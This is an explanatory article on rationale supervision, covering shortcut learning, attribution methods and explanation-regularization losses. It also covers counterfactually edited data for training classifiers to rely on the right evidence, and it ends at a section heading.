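# Rationale supervision: training classifiers to be right for the right reasons

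## How a classifier can be accurate for the wrong reasons

Rationale supervision means training a classifier on human reasons as well as on labels. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. It usually learns from many examples that people have labelled, and the labels record the right answer but not why it is right. To provide the reasons, people also mark the words that make a comment toxic, or explain the label in some other form. The part of an input that a person marks as the reason for its label is called a rationale, or highlight.

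Rationale supervision is meant to address a common problem. A classifier can get nearly every answer right on the data its makers have while relying on a feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer in that data. When conditions change, the feature no longer accompanies the right answer, and the classifier fails.

### Two rules, one dataset

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its average error on the labelled examples is low. Developers then test the model on held-out examples, chosen at random from the same collection. A model can do well at both steps by using any feature that predicts the label in that collection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom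 left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore use at least three features to solve the task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work on held-out pictures from the same source, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which one a model uses. A plain three-layer network used position, and when the researchers removed that cue, it did no better than guessing.

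Position here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. The pictures that exposed it form an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. OOD tests differ in what they change. In some of the ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the test data come from a source absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied no training images. In others, the sources stay the same but their proportions change, and the usual score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

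Held-out testing cannot show whether a classifier is accurate for the wrong reasons, because the held-out examples come from the same distribution, P, as the training examples. Let R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] be the average loss of a rule f on inputs X with labels Y from P. If two rules f and g agree on every input that P is likely to produce, R(f) and R(g) are practically equal, however much f and g disagree on inputs that P almost never produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models with near-equal held-out scores. They retrained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out performance stayed about the same, but performance on tests of specific behaviours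 varied.

A good score on one out-of-distribution test doesn't prove that a classifier is right for the right reasons. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a model can do well on one shifted test by accident and still fail on another.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the star and moon task, a classifier could use a good rule without losing accuracy. The best-known medical case is more troubling. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The project chose logistic regression over neural networks, a much more complex method, even though the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset and logistic regression reached only 0.77.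 (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived.)

The reason was a rule that a third, more readable system had extracted from the data: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatics who needed that care to survive.

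Held-out testing cannot catch this, because the asthmatics among the held-out patients also went to intensive care, so using the rule improves the model's test score. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural failures, in which the model with the best held-out score must use the misleading cue. They distinguish these from underspecification, where a sound model could have scored just as well.

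The project's members could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. Their worry looks justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients, and it reproduced the asthma pattern. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably because patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

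Whether a cue counts as a wrong reason depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care hospitals actually give. The same model needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. More data of the same kind would not reveal which use the model's makers intended, so someone has to specify it.

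### Toxic comments and the names of social groups

The same problem occurs in content moderation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the held-out set were toxic, so by Bayes' rule about 58% of comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity is therefore right more often than not on these data, and there were too few harmless uses to force it to use the context. The baseline still scored an AUC of 0.960 on the ordinary held-out test.

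*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared the first and sixth versions of the toxicity model in Perspective, a public moderation service, and found that the newer version had less of this bias but still had some. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) applied Perspective to machine-written text and found that 4.1% of the passages it flagged contained "gay", compared with 0.7% of all passages. One of the researchers read 50 such passages and judged 32% to be false alarms and another 34% to be unclear.

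### Three ways to count errors

Whether a classifier looks good depends heavily on which errors one counts. Take 1,000 invented comments, 100 of them hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless, names a social group | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Harmless, names no group | 25 | 825 | 850 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which here is (60 + 30 + 825) / 1,000, or 91.5%. That is only 1.5 percentage points better than a program that never flags anything, which would score 90%.

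It is harder to get a high macro F1 by ignoring the rare class. For each class, F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of items correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number in the class that the model missed. F1 is 120 / (120 + 45 + 40), or 0.59, for the hateful class and 0.95 for the harmless class. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.77, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The program that never flags anything has a macro F1 of 0.47.

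The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 45 / 900, or 5%, overall, but 20 / 50, or 40%, among harmless comments that name a social group. This difference can't be seen from the overall rate alone.

Real data show similar gaps. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic comments. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% on the worst group, mostly because it missed toxic comments. Another of their models, trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments, wrongly flagged about 28% of harmless comments that mentioned Black people and about 7% of those that mentioned Christians. Koh and colleagues warn that some of that gap may reflect noisier labels for some groups.

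### Finding out what a model relies on

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Three such methods recur throughout this literature.

An input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each element of the input. A large value means that a small change to that element would change the output a lot. Input gradients take little computation, but Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note in *Right for the Right Reasons* that they can be too small to be informative when the model is very sure of its answer.

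Many language models contain attention layers, which give each word a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and blend the words' internal representations in those proportions. Researchers disagree about whether these weights show how important each word is to a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a negative film review in which the model gave "waste" a high weight, then constructed quite different weights, favouring words such as "was", that left the prediction unchanged. In their recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 on the text classification tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded more mildly that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such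 results do not rule out attention as explanation altogether. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarizes the debate.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a classifier's prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each, runs the classifier f on each altered copy z, and fits a linear model g to the results. The fit minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The explanation consists of the weights of g, limited to a handful of words.

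The best demonstration in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After people removed many of the features that would not carry over, a retrained version scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the held-out posts, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

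### Plausible is not the same as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. Where human rationales exist, plausibility can be measured by how closely the model's attributions match them.

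Suppose a classifier flags the comment "Muslims are vermin" as hateful, and an attribution method highlights "vermin". Any annotator would approve of that highlight. But deleting "vermin" barely changes the hate score, while deleting "Muslims" sharply lowers it. The highlight is plausible to a human but unfaithful to the classifier, which relies mainly on "Muslims". A method that highlighted "Muslims" would have scored badly against the human rationale, but it would have been faithful and exposed the shortcut.

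Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because anyone who knew enough about how the model worked to judge an explanation would not need it. Faithfulness and plausibility may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations written by language models, though it tested only a few models.

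### Four ways to supply a reason

Human reasons enter training in four forms. Here is one hateful comment, "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out.", in each of them:

| Form | What a person adds to the label "hateful" |
|---|---|
| Highlight | Marks "vermin" and "Drive them out" |
| Edit | Writes "Muslims are neighbours. Invite them in." and labels it "not hateful" |
| Concepts | Names a religious group: yes. Compares people to animals: yes. Calls for exclusion: yes. Quotes hate speech to object to it: no. |
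| Written explanation | "The comment compares a religious group to pests and calls for its removal." |

Each form of rationale affects the model differently. With highlights, developers can penalize the model when its attributions disagree with the marked words, as Ross and colleagues did with input gradients. The edited pair keeps the word "Muslims" in both versions while the label flips, so the model can't use that word to tell the two versions apart. With concept labels, a model can first predict the named properties and then compute its verdict from them. With written explanations, a language model learns to produce an explanation along with its verdict.

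The forms also differ in what they can express. An annotator could fairly highlight "Muslims" as part of the reason a comment is hate speech, since the same comment about rats would not be. But the highlight would then reinforce the cue that causes false alarms. The concept list handles this better because it records that a group is present without treating that as sufficient. The pneumonia case shows a related weakness of highlights. A doctor would correctly mark asthma as relevant, but the model had the direction of its effect backwards. A highlight marks only where the evidence is, so the model still has to learn the direction from the labels, which were the source of the problem in that dataset.

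The claim under test is that a model trained on reasons will rely on them, and will therefore hold up when conditions shift. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour into line with that knowledge too. If the explanations aren't faithful, training could change the attributions while the model goes on using the old cue. Even a model that relies on exactly the words people marked may do poorly on new data, where hateful comments use different words.

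## Training on highlighted evidence

Researchers were training text classifiers on highlights before neural networks became dominant in the field. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews in which an annotator had marked the phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film. They saw the highlights as help with credit assignment, which here means working out which of a review's hundreds of words account for its label. A learning algorithm normally needs many reviews to do this.

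### Deleting the evidence

The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM). It represents a review as a vector x with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, gives each word a weight, and labels the review positive if the weighted sum w·x is above zero. Ordinary training finds the smallest weights that put each review's score on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made several contrast examples from each review, deleting one highlighted phrase each time. A good classifier should be less sure of the label once some of the evidence is gone. Let xᵢ be a review, yᵢ its label (+1 or −1), and vᵢⱼ the copy without its j-th highlighted phrase. Training minimizes

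½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ + C′ Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to two sets of constraints:

yᵢ (w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

yᵢ (w·xᵢ − w·vᵢⱼ) ≥ μ(1 − ξᵢⱼ)

The ξ terms, which can't be negative, let the classifier violate a constraint for a penalty, weighted by C for ordinary constraints and by C′ for those that come from highlights. The constant μ sets how much more confident the classifier must be about the full review than about the copy.

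A standard SVM program can handle this. Dividing the highlight constraint by μ gives it the same form as the ordinary constraint, with (xᵢ − vᵢⱼ)/μ in place of a review. One can therefore add these scaled differences to the training set as pseudo-examples with label yᵢ. The only complication is that such programs add a constant offset to every score, which the pseudo-examples must leave out because subtracting one score from another cancels it.

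The features here record only which words occur, so a pseudo-example contains only the words that disappear from the text when the phrase is deleted. Deleting "vermin" from the comment "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out." produces a constraint that sets a minimum for the weight of "vermin". "Muslims" appears in no highlight constraint, so its weight falls only indirectly. For example, if one evidence word and one shortcut word always occur together, the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 are (0.5, 0.5), because spreading the weight keeps ‖w‖² low. Adding a highlight constraint on the evidence word with μ = 0.8 changes the solution to (0.8, 0.2).

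With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. The test reviews came from the same collection, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifier would be as accurate on text from other sources. The unmarked text is also worth keeping, because an ordinary SVM trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse on whole reviews than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

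Deleting highlighted words is harmless when the features are single words. It is riskier when the features include grammatical structure, because the broken sentence may produce strange ones. Zaidan and colleagues suggest replacing the words with a neutral mask token instead. In images, there may be no good way to delete the highlighted evidence. Someone might highlight the crossing in a handwritten "8" to distinguish it from a "0", but turning those pixels white would create new shapes.

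Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, instead treated the highlights as data to predict. They modelled how an annotator who knew the true parameters θ would choose which phrases to mark, so that the choices carry information about θ. The 2007 paper had already sketched the objective of finding the θ that makes both the labels and the highlights probable. Such a model can allow for annotators who stop early or mark carelessly.

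### Penalizing gradients on irrelevant features

Ross and colleagues start from the unmarked part of the input. Their method works for any model that has gradients, neural networks included. It needs a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. For a highlighted comment, one could set A to 1 on every word outside the highlight. The full loss is

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

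where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for wrong answers. The middle term is large when a small change to an irrelevant feature would shift the model's log-probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding large gradients on the relevant features, for two reasons. Even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient when the model is confident. And nobody knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant feature's gradient should be zero.

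They also preferred penalizing irrelevant features to removing them, because annotators make mistakes. Under a soft penalty, the model can still use a feature wrongly marked as irrelevant if it helps enough.

Examples with no annotation add nothing to the penalty, so annotators need to cover only some of the data. A mask of all 1s makes the model less sensitive to every input, which can improve performance on new data by itself. A gain might therefore come from general smoothing rather than from the human reasons, so a fair experiment needs a comparison run with random masks.

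λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually tune such constants for accuracy on held-out data, which contain the same shortcut and so can favour a penalty that is too weak. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the gradient penalty are about the same size, which meant λ₁ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing the value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the model's predictions to random guesses.

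### Two models with the same prediction

A logistic model with two features, p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), shows what the penalty does. The first feature is real evidence and the second is a shortcut. Both are present, so x = (1, 1). Weights of (1.2, 1.0) and (2.2, 0) both give a score of 2.2, so the two models predict the same p = σ(2.2), or about 0.90, and have the same cross-entropy on this example.

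The ordinary penalty on large parameters actually favours the model that uses the shortcut, since 1.2² + 1.0² is 2.44 and 2.2² is 4.84.

The gradient penalty is lower for weights (2.2, 0) than for (1.2, 1.0). The log-probabilities of the two classes sum to log p + log(1 − p), and the derivative of this sum with respect to the shortcut feature is (1 − 2p)w₂. With weights (1.2, 1.0), p is about 0.90, so the derivative is about −0.80, and squaring it gives a penalty of about 0.64λ₁. With weights (2.2, 0), the penalty is zero because w₂ is zero.

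The factor (1 − 2p) has an odd consequence. At p = 0.5 it is zero, so an example exactly on the decision boundary adds nothing to the penalty, however large w₂ is. With more than two classes, the same thing happens when the model gives every class the same probability. Penalties on the gradients of other quantities have different blind spots. Here is the squared derivative with respect to the shortcut when w₂ = 1:

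| Quantity whose gradient the penalty uses | p = 0.5 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities (Ross and colleagues) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.0001 |
| Score before σ, the logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model could reduce a penalty on the probability by becoming more confident while still relying on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best, and that summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class.

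The logit avoids both problems in this example, and some recent work uses it. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) penalizes the gradients of each class's logit in training images that combine two source images. The penalty discourages the model from using one image's pixels as evidence for the other image's class. The mixing program records which pixels came from which source, so nobody has to highlight the evidence by hand.

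All these penalties control gradients at the training inputs, and a gradient describes only very small changes. A model can be insensitive to a small change in the embedding of the word "Muslims" and still change its prediction when someone replaces the word.

### Finding another explanation

The same penalty is useful when nobody has marked the irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues call this procedure "find another explanation":

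1. Train a model with no mask.
2. For each training example, find the features whose gradients are at least some fraction of the largest one, often 0.67, and set the mask to 1 there.
3. Train another model with the penalty on those features.
4. Add the features that this model relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a set of models that are about equally accurate but use different features. An expert then looks at their explanations and picks a model. In the task of telling stars from moons, where the first network used position, the next might use shape or the number of white pixels. The procedure does not identify which of these is the right reason, so it still needs human judgement, but only once per model rather than once per example. The examples on which the models disagree are also good candidates for more labelling.

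It suits underspecified problems, where a sound rule scores as well as the shortcut. It is less suitable for cases like the pneumonia data, where the asthma rule improves the held-out score, so a fall in accuracy might mean that the search has reached the model worth keeping.

### The cost of differentiating through a gradient

Ross and colleagues found that explaining one newsgroup post on a laptop took about 0.0005 seconds with input gradients and 2.59 seconds with LIME. They offer these timings only as a rough guide, but the gap explains why few people run LIME inside a training loop.

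Training on the gradient takes more computation than calculating it. The penalty already consists of derivatives, so working out how it changes with the model's parameters requires second derivatives of the form ∇θ∇ₓf. Software such as PyTorch computes these automatically. It runs the model forward, then backward to the inputs while storing the intermediate results, and then backward through both of those steps. This roughly doubles the arithmetic of an ordinary training step, and the stored results take extra memory. The software never has to build the full table of second derivatives, which would have an entry for every pair of parameter and input. Because Ross and colleagues add up the log-probabilities before differentiating, one backward pass to the inputs covers all the classes.

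Attribution methods that remove features and rerun the model avoid second derivatives, but a complete explanation takes at least one run per feature. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) reduced the number of runs in *VisFIS*, a method for models that answer questions about images, by explaining only a few features of each example at each training step. Using more computation for the explanations did not improve accuracy, and the plain gradient was the best attribution method of those they compared.

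### One loss, many attributions

The method of Ross and colleagues belongs to a family known as explanation regularization. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the general form as

L = L_cls + λ L_expl

where L_cls is the ordinary classification loss and L_expl measures how far the model's attributions are from the human highlight. The attribution method inside L_expl is the guided attribution. It has to be differentiable, and fast enough to run at every training step. Users of the finished model do not need highlights. Three guided attributions are common for text.

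Attention is the simplest attribution to guide. Language models such as BERT put a special summary token at the start of the text and compute the label from its final representation. The guided attribution is this token's attention to each word in the last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The model already computes these weights, so the loss needs no second derivatives. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, used a loss of this kind on four small language models, including BERT.

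But by the last layer, the representation at each word's position already includes information from other words. Suppose the summary token puts all its last-layer attention on "vermin", as the highlight requires. One layer down, the "vermin" position may have put 80% of its attention on "Muslims" and 20% on itself. The summary token then receives information that comes partly from "Muslims", but the last layer's attention weights don't show this.

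Attention rollout tries to trace such mixing. It averages each layer's table of attention weights with an identity matrix, which represents the connection that carries each word's representation upwards unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting tables together. In the lower layer, the "vermin" position becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 "vermin" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 "Muslims". In the upper layer, the summary token takes half from itself and half from the "vermin" position. If it attended only to itself in the lower layer, the final scores are 0.5 for the summary token, 0.3 for "vermin" and 0.2 for "Muslims". A loss on these scores directly affects the attention in both layers, whereas a loss on last-layer attention doesn't directly constrain the lower layer. Ferreira and colleagues found that models can satisfy a last-layer loss with little sign of a change in the evidence they use.

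Input-times-gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In the logistic example, using the logit as the output, the first model's features get scores of 1.2 and 1.0, which add up to its total score of 2.2. An absent feature gets a score of zero however large its weight, while the plain gradient still reveals the weight. Since the score contains a gradient, training on it also requires second derivatives.

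### How to score the disagreement

The explanation loss also needs a rule for comparing two lists of numbers. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six such rules, including mean absolute error, mean squared error and two measures based on cross-entropy. Most push the scores of highlighted words as high as possible and the rest as low as possible. The order loss requires only that every highlighted word outrank every unmarked one. For each highlighted word, it divides the word's score by the highest unmarked score and subtracts 1. If the result is negative, the loss is its square; otherwise the loss is zero.

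Suppose only "vermin" is highlighted in "Muslims are vermin". If the three words score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the mean absolute error from the target (0, 0, 1) is 0.40, and the order loss is (0.4/0.5 − 1)², or 0.04. If the scores change to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the order loss drops to zero, but the mean absolute error only falls to 0.33. Joshi and colleagues recommend the order loss when the highlights are noisy, but its tolerance also lets "Muslims" keep a score of 0.4 without penalty.

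Attention weights add up to 1, so the target cannot be 1 for every word in a five-word highlight. Ferreira and colleagues therefore divide the target by the number of highlighted words when they guide attention or rollout.

Harmless comments pose a harder problem because they may contain nothing to highlight. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses propaganda data in which sentences without propaganda have no marked words. An attention loss has no sensible target for such sentences, because the attention weights must sum to one even when no word is marked. Yet false alarms happen on harmless comments. Developers can get round this problem with a list of words declared relevant or irrelevant wherever they occur, which Joshi and colleagues call a task-level rationale. A penalty on the names of social groups could then apply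 to harmless comments as well as hateful ones, but it would ignore context.

With a fixed λ, a model may keep its classification loss low and leave the explanation loss high. Ferreira and colleagues tried a stricter version that minimizes L_cls subject to L_expl ≤ b, with b set close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach by training on that loss alone. This shows what happens when a model has to match the highlights, regardless of the effect on its accuracy.

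### Models that extract their evidence

Developers can train a model to output the highlight itself instead of guiding an attribution. Pruthi and colleagues distinguish evidence, which lets a person check a label, from an explanation of what the model did. The word "horror" predicts a negative film review because horror films get lower ratings on average, but no expert would mark it as a reason for the rating.

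Their design is classify-and-extract. It follows from writing the probability of a label y and a highlight e, given a text x, as

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The model has two parts that share a BERT encoder. The classifier predicts the label, and the extractor marks which words belong to the evidence. The extractor is a conditional random field, which takes neighbouring decisions into account and so tends to select whole phrases. Because the model predicts the label first, every labelled text can train the classifier, even if only a few have highlights. The extractor can also look for evidence for either label, which is useful for reviews that contain both praise and criticism.

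In the film-review experiment, fewer than 5% of the training reviews had highlights. Training the extractor and classifier together raised the extractor's F1 from 42.6 to 45.4, but label accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.3%. This small gain is unsurprising because the classifier still reads the whole text, and the loss doesn't require it to use the words the extractor selects. The highlights can influence the classifier only through the shared encoder. Pruthi and others found in 2022 that guiding attention worked better than training on both tasks, and Kamp and colleagues suggest that the shared encoder may not pass on enough of what the extractor learns.

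Extract-then-classify reverses the order:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | e)

Here the classifier receives only the extracted words, on the assumption that the rest of the text adds nothing. This is a much stronger restriction, because the classifier cannot use "Muslims" if the extractor drops it.

Early versions trained both parts together using only the labels. Choosing words is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so they relied on trial-and-error estimates that made training unstable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduced FRESH, which splits the work among three models. A support model learns the task from full texts, and an attribution method scores its input words. An extractor selects the highest-scoring words or continuous passage. A separate classifier then learns from those selections alone. The attributions need not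 be faithful to the support model, because the final classifier's only input is the extract.

FRESH lost little on long texts. On film reviews, it reached a macro F1 of 0.94 with 30% of the words, compared with 0.95 for the full text. The loss was larger on single sentences from reviews, where keeping 20% of the words lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.81. These results used no human highlights. When Jain and colleagues added them to the extractor's training, the score rose slightly on reports of clinical trials and not at all on a reading-comprehension task. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) later reimplemented the two neural designs and the SVM of Zaidan and colleagues to test them on data from other sources.

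The guarantee covers only which words the classifier read. The extractor still reads everything, and its choice of words can carry information. Pruthi and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, an extractor trained without highlights could select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classifier would then be accurate, and the extract would faithfully record what it read, but the extractor would have made the real decision. Training the extractor on human highlights penalizes this trick, but the extractor could still use a shortcut to decide which plausible phrases to select.

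### Four objectives from one highlight

Ying and colleagues combine several uses of a highlight in one loss. Their models answer questions about images, and people's annotations say which regions matter, but the definitions carry over to text. For the comment "Muslims are vermin. Drive them out.", with "vermin" and "Drive them out" highlighted, the four objectives are:

| Objective | What the loss measures | Aim for the example |
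|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy on the input with everything outside the highlight blanked out | "vermin. Drive them out" still counts as hateful |
| Uncertainty | Distance from equal class probabilities when the highlight itself is blanked out | "Muslims are" gives 50% for each label |
| Invariance | Total size of the attributions outside the highlight | "Muslims" and "are" score near zero |
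| Alignment | Cosine similarity between the attributions and the highlight, with higher similarity better | Scores are high on the highlight and low elsewhere |

The full loss adds these four terms to the ordinary classification loss, each with its own weight. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, sort them into two families. Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input and train the model's response to the change. Invariance and alignment constrain the attribution instead, so their usefulness depends on whether the attribution is faithful.

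Invariance resembles the penalty of Ross and colleagues, except that Ying and colleagues first scale the whole set of attributions to unit length, so only the share outside the highlight counts. A model therefore cannot reduce the loss by shrinking all its gradients, but it can do so by enlarging the gradients on relevant features, which Ross and colleagues had chosen not to encourage. Ying and colleagues also tried a version of invariance that compares the model's outputs with and without randomly chosen unmarked regions of the input, but the attribution version did better.

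The uncertainty objective can be unsuitable outside its original setting. When a question about an image has many possible answers, an even spread is sensible if the evidence is missing. For a harm classifier with two labels, an even spread means assigning a 50% probability that "Muslims are" is hateful. That is a poor target if nine comments in ten are harmless, and it could add to the false alarms the highlights are meant to prevent. The SVM constraint of Zaidan and colleagues is milder because it only requires the classifier's confidence to fall by some margin.

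Both objectives that change the input depend on what fills the blanks. Ying and colleagues compared five fillers while training with sufficiency and alignment. Setting every number in a blanked region to −1 gave 70.7% accuracy on development data and zeros gave 68.6%, but shuffling the numbers among the blanked regions gave only 46.1%. No filler is obviously neutral, and a half-blank input is unlike anything the model will receive in use. A person rewriting the text by hand can change the evidence and keep the sentence natural.

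## Training on edited examples and on labelled concepts

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to rewrite examples by hand instead of having a program blank out words. The resulting counterfactually augmented data (CAD) consists of ordinary training data plus copies of examples minimally edited to change the correct label.

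### How people write the edits

Kaushik and colleagues gave crowd workers film reviews and asked them to reverse the sentiment of each one. Each new version had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers edited each review. The researchers read all the edits, rejected about 2%, and kept one at random for each review, which left 1,707 pairs for training.

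They also collected edits for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" supports the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". An editor changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", which changed the label to contradiction. These labels can be debatable, since the woman might be using a tool while she reads. Other workers edited the hypothesis instead. Three further workers checked the label of each new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

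Training on the edits requires no new loss function. Developers add the edited texts, with their new labels, to the originals and train as usual. This works for any classifier and needs no second derivatives. The model gets no information about which edited text belongs to which original.

### Why a pair isolates the evidence

Suppose the word "horror" occurs in 30 of 100 negative reviews and 10 of 100 positive ones. A review containing the word is then negative 75% of the time. If editors rewrite every review to reverse its sentiment but keep its genre, they add 30 positive and 10 negative reviews containing "horror". In the combined data, the word occurs in 40 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues saw this effect in linear models, where "horror" and "romantic" had large weights after training on either the originals or the edits alone, but not after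 training on both.

By the same arithmetic, training on the edited reviews alone is no better than training on the originals alone. Among the edited reviews, 75% of those with "horror" are positive, so the word is still a shortcut, but it now predicts a positive label.

The effect on a single pair is easy to see in an SVM like the one Zaidan and colleagues used. Let x be "Muslims are vermin", labelled hateful, and x′ be "Muslims are neighbours", labelled harmless. With an offset b, the two ordinary constraints are

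w·x + b ≥ 1

w·x′ + b ≤ −1

Subtracting the second constraint from the first cancels the words that the two comments share and leaves w(vermin) − w(neighbours) ≥ 2. If these are the only examples, the smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are 1 for "vermin", −1 for "neighbours" and 0 for "Muslims". A highlight on "vermin" would only have set a minimum for that word's weight. The edit also adds a harmless comment that names a social group, and such comments were scarce in the Wikipedia toxicity data.

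But genuine evidence also cancels out if the editors leave it unchanged. Suppose a reviewer writes that a film "runs for three hours and is dull", and the editor replaces "dull" with "gripping". The running time was a mild but real reason for the bad review. It now appears equally often with both labels, so training teaches the model to ignore it. If editors always swap adjectives, the model may learn little more than a list of adjectives.

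In the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected, people turning negative reviews positive most often removed words like "bad", "worst" and "waste", and inserted words like "great", "good" and "best". They also used subtler methods, such as adding sarcastic quotation marks or presenting a fact as something the film had merely hoped to achieve. The two editors of a review often changed different parts of it, and on average they overlapped on only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. Keeping only one edited version of each review therefore discarded some useful variety.

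### The first results

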